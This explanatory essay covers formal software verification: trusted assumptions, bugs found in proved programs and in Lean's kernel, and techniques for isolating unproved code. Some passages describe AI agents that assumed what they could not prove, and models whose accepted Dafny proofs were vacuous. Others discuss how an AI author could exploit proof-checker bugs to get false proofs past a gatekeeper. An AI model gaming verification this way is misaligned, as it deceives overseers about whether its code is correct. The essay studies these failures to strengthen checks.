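Drivers are the next layer out from a kernel, and Zhao and colleagues verified one for a common Ethernet card. They proved that the driver accesses only the card's permitted addresses, writes only permitted values, follows the operating system's rules for exchanging data, and loses none of the addresses and lengths that identify packets. Their proof uses a model of the card that they wrote. When the driver reads a register called EIR, the model allows any 32-bit number as the result, so the proof must cover them all, much as the type `Word` did for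 the sensor. When the driver writes to EIR, the model permits only one constant. The driver's users therefore trust that the card behaves as the model describes and that its initialisation leaves it in a valid state.

The Pancake driver also depends on a translator from Pancake to a verification language, on the solver behind that language, and on neighbouring parts of the operating system. The compiler's theorem covers only programs that start at the main function, but the operating system calls the driver at several entry points. Zhao and colleagues plan to prove the translator correct and extend the theorem, but they say "there will always be a *trusted computing base*".

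*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes work on SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows. The Aeneas tool translates the Rust code into Lean functions, AI agents write proofs about these functions, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs. The proofs show that the code computes what the published standards define and never stops with a run-time error. More than half of the verified Rust is still experimental or exists only for verification, but the ML-KEM and SHA-3 code is in the library itself.

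Fast cryptography relies on special processor instructions, which Lean does not define. Ho and colleagues described 133 low-level operations from the manufacturers' manuals. They wrote 122 of these descriptions as ordinary Rust code, which they could run and compare with the real instructions, and 11 as Lean axioms. They also trust the Rust compiler, Aeneas and the library's C interface, and they didn't try to prove that the code leaks no secrets through timing. Some proofs use `native_decide`, the tactic that the *Vero* benchmark rejects. A gate that permitted only Lean's three standard axioms would therefore reject this development as it stands, even though Lean alone could never prove the facts stated in the instruction axioms.

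A few projects have extended the proof to the processor. *Integration Verification across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) joined proofs about software, including an Ethernet driver, to proofs about the hardware that runs it. Zhao and colleagues note that the system is simple enough to need no operating system in the usual sense, and that it had a tenfold performance overhead. The CakeML project also designed and verified a small processor, so for programs on that processor, the description of the instruction set follows from a proof about the circuit design. Both proofs stop at the hardware design, so neither shows that a physical chip built from it behaves the same way.

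The table lists each project's reported size and effort. Ringer and colleagues collected the figures for CompCert and most of those for seL4.

| System | Verified code | Specifications, models and proofs | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, original version | about 4,500 lines | about 30,500 lines | not given |
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 480,000 lines by 2014 | about 20 person-years for the first proofs; $350 per line of C |
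| Pancake Ethernet driver | 411 lines | 1,247 lines | about three person-months |
| SymCrypt in Rust | 16,680 lines | about 207,000 lines of Lean | a few dollars per line of Rust |

These rows aren't directly comparable. The Pancake proofs are short because an automatic solver does most of the proving and because the properties are narrower than a full specification. The 2014 total for seL4 includes later proofs as well as the first ones. Ho and colleagues' estimate is for verification with tools that took years to build, and they decline to quantify how much AI has improved productivity. Still, one part of ML-KEM initially took them about six months to verify, while a whole additional algorithm now takes an agent about a week, plus a few days of human review. If that trend continues, fewer things should go unproved merely because of the effort required.

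### Why every chain of proofs ends in a measurement

Each of these proofs rests on a model of the layer below it. Let *P* be the claim that a running program meets its specification, and consider three claims that could support it:

*M*₁: the compiled program behaves as the language's semantics define.

*M*₂: the processor carries out each instruction as its manual defines.

*M*₃: the parts of the chip behave like the logic gates in its design.

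A proof about the program establishes *M*₁ ⇒ *P*. A verified compiler adds *M*₂ ⇒ *M*₁, and a verified processor design adds *M*₃ ⇒ *M*₂. Together these give

*M*₃ ⇒ *P*

*M*₃ has replaced the compiler and the processor's design in the list of assumptions. If a physicist derived *M*₃ from a model of how electrons move through silicon, that model would become the new assumption. The regress argument is that each further proof replaces the last premise with a lower-level one, but still needs a premise.

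The same problem arises in the mathematics. Researchers have used Coq to verify an implementation of much of its own kernel, which makes a programming error in the kernel less likely. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Mathematicians have shown that Coq's core logic is consistent if a strong version of set theory is, which leaves open whether that set theory is consistent.

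Verification is still useful even though the regress always leaves something unproved, because the new premise can be much better than the old one. Every program on a given processor relies on the same *M*₂, so all the processor's users test it, whereas only its author may have tested the claim that one program is correct. The new premise can also be much easier to read. An auditor of SymCrypt's verified Rust can review 2,827 lines of core specifications and instruction axioms instead of 16,680 lines of optimised code, although the trusted tools and the theorem statements also need attention.

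In practice, the regress ends when people stop deriving the model and compare it with the physical world. Ho and colleagues ran their descriptions of instructions against real processors. Researchers have also tested a formal description of Arm's 64-bit instruction set against Arm's own validation suite. Monniaux and Boulmé think that further comparing CompCert's model of assembly code and its calling conventions with the actual machine would increase trust in CompCert more than further work on the foundations of Coq. The bugs they found were all outside the verified parts, which is some evidence for their view.

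Measurement can't be complete, though. An instruction that combines two 256-bit registers has 2⁵¹² possible pairs of inputs, or about 10¹⁵⁴, and no laboratory will ever test more than a tiny fraction of them. Chips also age, so a test result may no longer hold later. A proof can't compensate for a wrong model either. One CompCert variant once contained an incorrect description of a load instruction, and all its proofs still went through. The lowest premise is therefore a scientific claim, which a great deal of evidence can support but not prove.

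### A ban on everything unproved

The strictest version of the ban allows nothing unproved anywhere in the system. No physical computer can satisfy it, because *M*₃ or something like it always remains, and a program that reads a sensor also depends on the sensor working correctly. Even an AI that could prove every true statement about the program, the compiler and the circuit design would still have to find out by observation whether the chip matches the design.

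Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a capable adversary may find a way to violate any safety property that lacks a proof. On a real machine, an adversary may also violate a proven property by attacking the assumptions of the proof. A proof about software doesn't stop someone from heating the chip or replacing the sensor. This is a reason to keep the lowest-level assumptions few and well tested, but it doesn't support a rule that forbids them.

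A weaker rule would ban unproved code and unproved circuit designs but accept stated premises about physical behaviour. People could satisfy it in principle, and the systems with verified processors come close on a small scale. Today it would exclude almost everything else, including seL4 because of its assembly and boot code, and SymCrypt because its proofs stop at the Rust code. It would also exclude every program that uses an ordinary commercial processor, unless the manufacturer had proved the design.

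The seL4 developers defend their assumptions by arguing that an exhaustive list lets a reviewer concentrate on a few small, specific pieces instead of thousands of lines of code. This argument is strongest for assumptions that nobody can prove. How reasonable it is to accept the others depends on how much work a proof would take, which changes over time. In 2009 it was reasonable to assume that a verified kernel's compiler was correct. A tool can now check the compiler's output automatically, so a gatekeeper could fairly require that check.

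## Where do programs with complete proofs still fail?

If a proof is complete and its assumptions hold, the program does what its specification requires. When a program with a complete proof still fails, the bug may be in unproved code next to the proved code, or in a component the proof assumes is correct, such as the runtime. The proof checker may also have accepted an invalid proof, or the specification may not require what people wanted. Researchers have found examples of all four, many of them in 2026.

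### Earlier bug hunts

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to test compilers. The researchers used it for three years and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and translated some wrongly without warning.

CompCert was one of these compilers. Csmith found bugs in its unproved front end but none in its proved optimisation passes, the middle stage where all the other compilers had bugs. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes the researchers as saying that the version of CompCert under development in early 2011 was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong translations, after about six CPU-years of trying. Random testing can't show that no bugs are left, and CompCert had fewer places for bugs because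 it performed fewer optimisations than its main rivals. But the proof is the obvious explanation for why CompCert lacked a whole class of bugs found in every other compiler.

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested three verified systems that coordinate several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. All of the bugs were outside the verified protocols. Most were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects a protocol to the network and the disk, and the others were in specifications and verification tools.

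People wrote the code and proofs in both of these studies. In 2026, researchers could look for bugs in a library whose code and proofs an AI had written.

### lean-zip

zlib is a widely used C library for compressing data. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, announced that Claude had converted it to Lean with minimal human guidance. De Moura is Lean's chief architect, and his colleague Kim Morrison ran the experiment. Claude first wrote a readable Lean version, called lean-zip, which passed zlib's existing tests. It then proved theorems about this version. The main one is, in simplified notation,

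decompress(compress(*d*, *level*)) = *d*

for every compression level and all data *d* smaller than 2³⁰ bytes, or one gigabyte. The size limit comes from a step bound that Claude used to build the proof, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it.

This theorem is useful but doesn't cover everything people want from a compression library. A compressor and decompressor that only copied their input would satisfy it too. De Moura's evidence that lean-zip behaves like the original library is that it passed the original's tests. The theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip itself has compressed, but a decompressor that receives files from the internet has to cope with damaged and hostile ones.

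In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip with hostile files and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. A Claude agent tested the program by fuzzing, which means running it on a huge number of automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, so that claims of correctness wouldn't lead the agent to stop early, and also removed an optional link to the original C library.

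The agent ran 16 fuzzers on compression and several archive formats for about 19 hours. It also used tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the code that Lean had generated from lean-zip, but four inputs crashed the program. The agent traced the crashes to two bugs.

The first was in Lean's runtime, in a C++ function that reserves memory for arrays. An array of *n* bytes needs 24 more bytes for bookkeeping, so the function reserved 24 + *n*. On a 64-bit machine, this sum wraps around to zero when it reaches 2⁶⁴. For the largest possible *n*, the result is

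24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps to 23

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then read data from the file as if it had room for all *n*. The extra data overwrote neighbouring memory, a heap buffer overflow that attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. The bug was in every version of Lean at the time, and a proposed fix soon followed.

The second bug was in lean-zip's own archive parser, which reads a ZIP file's header for the size of its contents. The parser requested that much memory without comparing the number with the file's real size. If the header of a 156-byte file listed several exabytes of contents, the program ran out of memory and crashed. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first. An attacker could use this bug to shut down a service that opens uploaded archives.

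The archive parser had no theorems, even in the original project. It is easy to lose track of which parts a proof covers. Gopinathan describes the stripped-down code in the setup as "purely the verified code", although it included this parser.

The two bugs are connected because the parser passed an unchecked number from the file to a runtime routine that mishandled very large numbers. If the parser had rejected sizes larger than the file, a malicious ZIP file could not have triggered either bug this way, although the runtime bug would still have put other Lean programs at risk.

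The clean result for the proved code is weaker evidence for the value of proofs than it looks. The agent's tools mostly detect crashes and memory errors, while the theorem is about getting the right data back. Lean also prevents most memory errors in ordinary programs, even without proofs. Claude, which didn't know that proofs existed, credited the code's memory safety to Lean's type system and its rules for recursion. A Lean version of zlib with no theorems might have done nearly as well in this test.

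### Does this count against the proof?

In his March 2026 talk *Lean*, de Moura had presented the result with the words "Not tested. Proved." Gopinathan's title was a reply to claims like this, and programmers discussing the post online disagreed about whether the title was fair.

Some thought the title implied a flaw in the proof, although neither bug was in code the proof covered. The theorem was true even before anyone fixed the runtime. In their view, a bug in Java's runtime isn't a bug in every Java program, and the same should apply to Lean.

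Others replied that people run the whole executable. If a thief uses a buffer overflow to steal someone's money, it doesn't help the victim to learn that the overflow was in the runtime. Some also thought the advertising had encouraged people to expect a program with no bugs.

The two sides mostly agree about the facts. The case doesn't undermine the proof, since nobody has found data for which the theorem fails, but it is a reason not to assume that a program with a proof has no exploitable bugs. A gatekeeper decides whether an executable may run, so it has to account for bugs in every part of that executable, including the parts the program's author didn't write.

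The overflow was in Lean's runtime, which the official kernel also runs on when it checks proofs. In September 2026, Lean's developers disclosed a different runtime bug that could make the kernel accept a false proof. Some defenders of the proof had therefore been too optimistic in arguing that the overflow mattered little because it was in the runtime and not the kernel.

### When the proof checker is wrong

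A soundness bug lets a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement, and one such bug can be enough to prove any statement. Lean has had soundness bugs, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found them in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. In the summer of 2026, they turned up faster than before, often with the help of AI.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. An attacker who could do that already had simpler ways to cheat. Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted sources, and the bug did not affect it. They released the fix on 22 July.

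A more serious case followed three days later, when Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it contained no `sorry`. The disproof passed because the kernel failed to check part of the definition of a data type.

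Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a small proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix within an hour, and the notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) are dated the same day. This bug did affect comparator. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists all versions before 4.32.2 as vulnerable, along with the first test release of 4.33.0, and rates the severity medium.

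The false disproof also passed nanoda, one of the independent kernels. According to de Moura's account, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, nanoda performed the check that the official kernel had left out but had an unrelated bug, and Kumar's file exploited the bugs in both kernels. The maintainer had fixed nanoda's bug a week before the report, so an up-to-date copy rejected the proof. Lean4Lean, another independent kernel, contained the official kernel's bug because its developers had ported that part of the code.

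De Moura concludes that checking with a second kernel still works, because the attack needed two distinct bugs. The second kernel does help, but less than it would if the kernels failed at random. Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one false proof in a thousand. If their errors are independent, a random false proof gets past both only once in a million. But an adversary can search each kernel for a bug and then build one proof that uses both. Kumar believes nanoda's bug came to light around the same time by coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of it.

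The developers then reviewed the kernel more widely. The notes for version 4.33.0 (10 August 2026) list three more confirmed soundness bugs, one of which affected comparator. The notes for version 4.34.0 (14 September 2026) describe another three, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel. The third was in how the runtime counts references to objects in memory, and it made the April argument about the runtime look too optimistic.

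Trail of Bits, a security company, found a related problem while using GPT-5.6 to test a method of code review. For some inputs, Lean's logical definition of a string function disagreed with the compiled version. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses this disagreement to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The company stresses that the kernel was not at fault. The false proof used `native_decide`, the tactic that accepts a compiled program's answer without checking it.

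The table covers the two July bugs and the four that Lean fixed in version 4.34.0.

| Bug | Version with the fix | Independent checks that missed it | Checks that catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check on some definitions | 4.32.1 | none reported | comparator |
| Missing check on data types (the Collatz case) | 4.32.2 | comparator, Lean4Lean, older nanoda | current nanoda |
| Faulty memory of earlier comparisons | 4.34.0 | none reported | nanoda, lean-inductive-models |
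| Wrong test for whether something is a proposition | 4.34.0 | nanoda | probably Lean4Lean |
| Runtime's reference counts | 4.34.0 | none reported | kernels that don't use Lean's runtime |
| String function (not a kernel bug) | 4.34.0 | none reported | a list of permitted axioms |

No single checker caught every bug. nanoda caught one that the official kernel missed, but shared another with it. The runtime bug could not affect nanoda, which is written in Rust, but Lean4Lean is written in Lean, so it depends on the same runtime as the official kernel. A gate that relies on independent rechecking therefore needs up-to-date kernels that share as little code as possible.

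The repairs were mostly simple. The developers replaced the faulty record of comparisons with a plainer one, added the missing checks, and made reference counts stop at their maximum instead of wrapping around. They also made the kernel check some of its own intermediate results, which should stop some undiscovered bugs.

Lean's developers say that the three bugs from OpenAI require a deliberately constructed input, so they don't threaten people who are only checking their own work. A gatekeeper is at greater risk, because the author of the code it checks may be an AI that can search for such inputs. However, all of these bugs became known because people reported or published them, and none of these sources describes an agent that used one to get ordinary code accepted.

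The string bug strengthens the case for refusing `native_decide` by default. The compiler mismatch would otherwise have damaged only programs using one unusual string operation, but `native_decide` made it possible to prove any statement with it. The extra axiom in Trail of Bits' example had an automatically generated name instead of `Lean.ofReduceBool`, the name used in older descriptions of the tactic. A gate that searched for the old name would have missed the axiom, while a gate with a list of permitted axioms would have rejected it.

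### Proofs of too little

Even with a perfect checker and runtime, a program can pass verification because its author asked the verifier to prove very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in one system in *Verified but Vacuous*. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a 2025 design in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler translates it into Python. They ran it ten times on each of the 164 short tasks in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark.

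Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1%. Among the accepted programs:

- 94.7% had no postcondition.
- 3.4% had postconditions, but none that referred to a function or predicate defined in the specification.
- 1.9% had a postcondition that did refer to one.

On two other sets of tasks, the last figure was 2.7% and 2.3%.

When a routine has no postcondition, Dafny still proves that it terminates and reads arrays only within their bounds. But it proves nothing general about the answer, so a routine that should return the largest number in a list could return anything. The programs probably look like this because the model copied the prompt's worked example, which has a routine with no postcondition followed by run-time tests written as `expect` statements. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report results, since the original designers never claimed to prove more.

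They also warn against reading the 1.9% as the share of meaningful proofs. For a routine that doubles a number, the postcondition `r == 2 * x` describes the right answer completely, but it fails their test because it doesn't refer to a separate specification. A predicate that is always true would pass. A missing postcondition also doesn't mean that the code is wrong, since 92.6% of all the programs passed the benchmark's basic tests. The 94.7% figure is easier to interpret, because a program without any postcondition has no general proof that its answers are correct.

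The researchers then tested their own system, which rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. They applied it to two sets of Rust tasks and counted only programs in which every component had passed. Of these programs, 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) in the first set and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) in the second still failed hidden tests.

A weak specification can cause this. Here is a version of their example, a routine that should return the largest number in a list:

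```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) {
  r >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)
{
  r := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts this program, and the postcondition refers to the specification as required. But for the list 5, 3, 7 the routine returns 0. For a non-empty list, a correct predicate would need two conditions:

(∃ *i*. *r* = *nums*[*i*]) ∧ (∀ *i*. *nums*[*i*] ≤ *r*)

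The first requires *r* to be a member of the list, and the second requires it to be at least as large as every other member. If either is missing, some wrong answers pass.

Some of the failures could come from errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the hidden tests, and Vempaty and colleagues don't claim that weak specifications explain them all. For the second set, however, they also applied a check that turns each postcondition into a program and tests whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Of the 1,316 programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 passed this check and met the benchmark's other requirements, which include having the right preconditions. Since the other 781 had accepted proofs and working code, most probably had inadequate contracts.

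These results come from one model family and from short exercises, where the intended behaviour is easy to state. Larger programs have more requirements that someone can forget, like the order of the hashed values in Philipp's SSH code.

### What a ban on escape hatches would have caught

These failures all come from programs and proofs that a verifier had already accepted, so they can't show how many bugs a ban on escape hatches prevents. Better evidence for a ban comes from the agents that assumed whatever they couldn't prove. But the failures do show what could still get past a gatekeeper that rejects every declared escape hatch.

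Of the six bugs in the table, a ban on escape hatches would have stopped only the string bug, because its false proof had to declare an extra axiom. A proof that exploits a kernel bug doesn't need an axiom or a `sorry`, so a gate that checks for those would miss it. A ban might also make kernel bugs more attractive to a determined adversary by blocking easier methods.

The archive parser would have passed too, because it was ordinary Lean code and Lean doesn't require a theorem about every function. Dafny and SPARK are somewhat stricter, since they check all analysed code for errors such as invalid array accesses. But they don't check whether a program can run out of memory, so they would probably have accepted the parser as well.

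Whether the ban would have protected users from the runtime overflow depends on how far it extends. If it covers only the submitted code, it has no effect on the runtime. If it also covers every routine implemented outside Lean, it would have protected users, but only by rejecting every Lean program that reads a file. It would also have rejected the proved compression code, because its byte arrays get their memory from the same C++ function.

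Banning escape hatches does not catch a missing or weak postcondition. The faulty `Max` routine has a complete proof and contains no assumptions, skipped regions or foreign code.

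## How can unproved code be isolated from proved code?

The overflow in Lean's runtime overwrote neighbouring memory, which could have held an array that proved code was using. A proof's guarantees about such an array hold only if no statement hidden from the verifier changes it, so unproved code that shares the program's memory can break those guarantees even when the proof is valid. Isolating the unproved code means building the program so that the proof depends on that code as little as possible.

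### One byte past the end of a buffer

Suppose a hospital uses a program that displays X-ray images. Its developers have proved the program itself, but the images arrive as compressed files, which an unproved C library decodes. The program passes the decoder a file and an array for the pixels, each a byte from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The decoder returns the number of pixels it wrote.

```
method {:extern} Decode(file: array<bv8>, pixels: array<bv8>) returns (n: int)
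  modifies pixels
  ensures  0 <= n <= pixels.Length
```

`bv8` is Dafny's type for a group of eight bits. The `modifies` line permits the decoder to change the pixel array and nothing else. In other words, for every address *a* outside that array,

memory after the call (*a*) = memory before the call (*a*)

The verifier relies on this to carry everything it knows about the rest of memory across the call.

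Suppose the pixels occupy addresses 1000 to 1999. The next array in memory is a list of patients, which begins at address 2000 with its length, 20. The header of a damaged file overstates the number of pixels by one. The decoder doesn't check the header, so it writes a white pixel, 255, to address 2000. Most processors store the lowest byte of a number first, so the length of the patient list changes from 20 to 255.

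Later, a proved loop prints every patient's name. The verifier has shown that the loop's index is always smaller than the length of the list, and this is still true. But there are only 20 names, so the loop also reads 235 entries of unrelated memory. A run-time bounds check wouldn't help, because it would compare the index with the same wrong length. As a result, fully proved code crashes or shows the wrong name. *Building Bridges* (Schuermann, Toubes and colleagues, 2025) describes the same danger in Rust, where a C function that writes one position outside a buffer could overwrite the length of a Rust array.

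The X-ray program needs the decoder to leave other memory alone, return a sensible count, and produce the right picture. No single technique ensures all three.

### Wrapping the decoder

The easiest technique is a wrapper like the one around the random-number generator, a small module that is the only part of the program allowed to call the unproved code. The foreign contract should guarantee only what callers need. The X-ray program needs only a check that the decoder filled the array, so its developers can delete the `ensures` line from `Decode` and have the wrapper compare the numbers.

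```
method LoadImage(file: array<bv8>, pixels: array<bv8>) returns (ok: bool)
  modifies pixels
{
  var n := Decode(file, pixels);
  ok := n == pixels.Length;
}
```

If the decoder returns an absurd count, `ok` is false and the program can show an error message. This check takes one comparison per image. Any eight bits make a valid pixel, so the program doesn't have to assume anything about the array's contents either. The verifier still assumes that the decoder changes only the pixel array and eventually returns, but both assumptions now come from one declaration that a reviewer can find.

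MISRA C takes the same approach to assembly language, which a C compiler can't check. Directive 4.3 requires programmers to encapsulate and isolate it, for example in its own function.

Rust programmers routinely wrap unsafe code in safe functions. The standard library's growable array contains unsafe pointer operations, but its public functions test every index first, so safe code can't misuse them. A wrapper like this is sound if no safe caller can make it cause undefined behaviour. Xu (2025) argues in *A Trace-based Approach for Code Safety Analysis* that it's a mistake to judge the soundness of a single method on its own. For example, a method that reads an array element through a raw pointer may rely on a stored length. If another method in the same module sets that length incorrectly, which it can do without unsafe code, the read can go out of bounds. A reviewer therefore has to read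 the whole module, not just the lines marked `unsafe`.

People can also prove that a wrapper is sound. *Modular Formal Verification of Rust Programs with Unsafe Blocks* (2022) explains how an earlier project, RustBelt, did this for a formal language close to one of the Rust compiler's internal representations. The usual proof that a language is type-safe shows that a program which follows the typing rules still follows them after each step of execution. That method fails for unsafe code, which deliberately breaks the rules. RustBelt instead defines each type by what must be true of its values and what other code may do with them. For each library that uses unsafe code, somebody then proves that the implementation behaves as the types in its interface require. Safe programs whose only unsafe libraries have been proved this way can't cause undefined behaviour, however they combine them.

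RustBelt's approach needs a separate proof for each library, and it wouldn't cover a decoder written in C. A Rust wrapper around that decoder would still depend on assumptions about the C code, and such wrappers are easy to get wrong. Schuermann and colleagues give an example of a faulty wrapper that still compiles, written for a C encryption routine. In one mode, the routine writes its result to the same memory as its input. The wrapper then creates a read-only reference to memory that already has a writable reference. Rust forbids this because its compiler optimises code on the assumption that memory behind a read-only reference doesn't change.

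Rust developers interviewed for *A Mixed-Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024) tried to limit how much Rust and C interact. They typically avoided turning C pointers into Rust references, because they would have had to work out by hand how long the C memory stays valid. Rust code can also treat a foreign object as opaque, holding a pointer to the object without a description of its contents. The X-ray program could treat the decoder's internal state this way, since the program never needs to read that state.

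### Checking every crossing

The wrapper checks one number, and "Securing Verified IO Programs Against Unverified Code in F*" (Andrici, Ciobâcă and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this approach for F*, a language for writing programs together with their proofs. Its system, SCIO*, converts the assumptions a proved program makes about unproved code into run-time checks wherever control passes between the two.

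SCIO*'s main example is a web server with a proof that it responds to every request. An unproved routine, the handler, works out each response. The server's proof assumes that the handler either answers the client or reports an error, but a malicious handler could report success without sending anything. SCIO* therefore wraps the handler in a function that checks whether it has written to the client and returns an error if it hasn't. The server then sends the client an error message, which counts as a response. The server's own code needs no such checks, because its proof already covers them.

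Some checks must happen before the handler returns. For example, the server also assumes that the handler opens files only in one folder, and a later check couldn't undo the harm if the handler had opened a password file and sent its contents over the network. SCIO* therefore gives the handler no direct access to files or the network. The handler has to use a library that checks each operation against a policy before performing it. Andrici and colleagues proved in F* that these checks are sufficient, so the server keeps its overall guarantee with any handler linked to it.

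A designer still has to choose assumptions that a program can check. F* can express specifications that no program can evaluate, and others that would be too slow to evaluate or could only be checked imprecisely. The record of past file and network operations also grows without limit, so in practice the library keeps a summary with just enough detail for its policy.

The handler must also be written in a subset of F*, which prevents it from writing to arbitrary memory. A C decoder has no such restriction and could overwrite the library's records or the checks themselves. Some compilers can insert bounds checks in unproved code, and NVIDIA requires them to stay on in code outside SPARK. Such a check would have stopped the decoder before it reached address 2000. Ordinary C compilers don't insert them, so the X-ray program needs another way to stop a bad write before it happens.

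### Giving the decoder its own memory

An operating system gives each process its own memory, and the processor stops one process from accessing another's. If the X-ray program runs the decoder as a separate process and shares only the file and the pixel array with it, the decoder cannot access the patient list. The extra pixel either lands in the decoder's own memory or crashes the decoder.

Software fault isolation gives similar protection inside a single process. A special compiler adds instructions before the library's memory accesses, so that the library can reach only a region set aside for it. For a region that runs from *low* to *high*, an access to address *p* goes ahead only if

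*low* ≤ *p* < *high*

In *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020) tried both methods on six libraries in the Firefox browser, including its JPEG and PNG decoders. For fault isolation they used Google's Native Client, which was already being phased out.

| | Fault isolation | Separate processes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty call (0.02 µs without isolation) | 0.22 µs | 0.47 to 7.4 µs |
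| Decoding most JPEG images | 23–32% slower | less than 41% slower |
| Loading a web page | 3% slower | 13% slower |
| Peak memory | 25% more | 18% more |

The figures for processes depend on careful engineering, including reserving a processor core for the sandboxes. A simpler version made pages load 167% slower. Among images, small, highly compressed JPEGs slowed down the most, by roughly 80% with fault isolation and 140% with processes, because the program switches in and out of the decoder often relative to the amount of decoding. The added time was still less than 1.5 milliseconds per image. An X-ray program would easily be fast enough with any of these delays.

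The harder problem was that Firefox's own code had always trusted the libraries. While decoding, the JPEG library can request that Firefox skip a number of input bytes. If a hostile library specifies more bytes than remain and Firefox doesn't check the number, Firefox moves its pointer out of range. The sandbox can't prevent this, because the mistake happens outside it. Data in shared memory is also risky, because the library can change a number after Firefox has checked it and before Firefox uses it.

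Narayan and colleagues built a C++ framework called RLBox to find these mistakes. It gives every value from the library a special type, `tainted`. For example, the compiler doesn't allow a tainted value to decide a branch until the programmer has passed it through a validator, a function that tests it. In the six libraries, RLBox identified 100 places that needed validation, and 35 different validators of a few lines each were enough. Isolating a library took a little over two days on average.

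Narayan and colleagues assume that the hand-written validators are correct. RLBox also has an escape hatch, `unsafeUnverified()`, which removes the tainted type without a test. Firefox reasonably uses it for decoded pixels, because any bytes make a picture and copying them would take time. But anyone who audits the boundary has to search for this function, much as they would search for `assume` in a proof.

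The protection also depends on whatever confines the library. Native Client came with a separate program that checked the finished machine code, so users didn't have to trust the compiler that inserted the tests, much as in Necula's scheme. For the released version of Firefox, the team switched to WebAssembly, a portable code format that confines a program to its own memory. They first used it on a font library, whose code ran 85% slower, which they blamed mostly on immature compilers.

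Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) announced that Firefox 95 would use this kind of sandbox on all supported platforms. Firefox's developers compile a module to WebAssembly, translate it back into C with wasm2c, and compile that C as usual. A mistake in either translation could weaken the sandbox. The Hacker News (2021) lists the five modules involved, which handle fonts, spelling, audio files and XML, but not image decoding. Geeky Gadgets (2021) quotes Mozilla's explanation that some components, which it didn't name, share too much memory with the rest of the browser or can't tolerate the slowdown.

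Isolation also doesn't guarantee that the decoder will be available when it's needed. *Exploring the Environmental Benefits of In-Process Isolation for Software Resilience* (2023) criticizes earlier sandboxes for unsafe Rust code for this, and proposes letting the safe code take an alternative action after a memory violation. This is fairly simple in the X-ray program if the decoder runs in a separate process. The program can set a time limit, stop the process if it doesn't respond, and report that the image is unreadable. The time limit also removes the need to assume that the decoder always returns.

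### When a value is legal in C but not in Rust

If the X-ray program were written in Rust, the decoder could still break its memory safety from inside a perfect sandbox. *Memory Safety is Merely Table Stakes* (Schuermann, Toubes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a C function that returns a status of 0, 1 or 2. In C, these statuses are just names for integers, so the function may legally return 3. The Rust compiler relies on a three-value type never holding a fourth value, so accepting that 3 as a status could break memory safety.

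The Rust program stores the status in a larger type that holds either a status with an array, or a text string. To save space, the compiler marks the second case by putting a 3 where the status would go. If the C function returns 3, the Rust program treats the array as a string and may read past the array's end. A sandbox around the C code doesn't stop this, because the faulty read happens in Rust code, which is allowed to access Rust's memory. A decoder's status code could cause the same error.

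Schuermann and colleagues built the Omniglot framework to prevent such errors. Its tools declare the foreign function with a weaker type, here a plain integer, for which every bit pattern is legal. A wrapper then tests the integer and either converts it to the three-valued type or returns an error. The type `Word` did the same job in the sensor program.

Omniglot must also handle checked values that change later, since any call to the decoder may modify the data in its memory. Each checked reference therefore expires at the next foreign call, and the Rust compiler rejects any later use of it. This happens at compile time, so it adds no run-time overhead. However, the foreign code must not run in the background while Rust code is reading the foreign code's memory.

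The table shows how much each part slowed down six C libraries. The last column is the slowdown that Omniglot's checks add beyond memory isolation.

| Library | Task | Isolation | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoLib | authentication code for 4 kB | 0.44% | 0% |
| LittleFS | writing and reading a file | 20.1% | 0.5% |
| LwIP | answering a network ping | 52.1% | 3.4% |
| Brotli | compressing and decompressing 1 kB | 0.6% | 0% |
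| libsodium | hashing 32 kB | 3.4% | 0% |
| libpng | decoding a small image | 12.7% | 0.8% |

Checking takes little time, and for plain bytes the compiler can remove the check altogether. Switching in and out of the sandbox takes longer, and the added time is most noticeable when the task is short, as with the ping.

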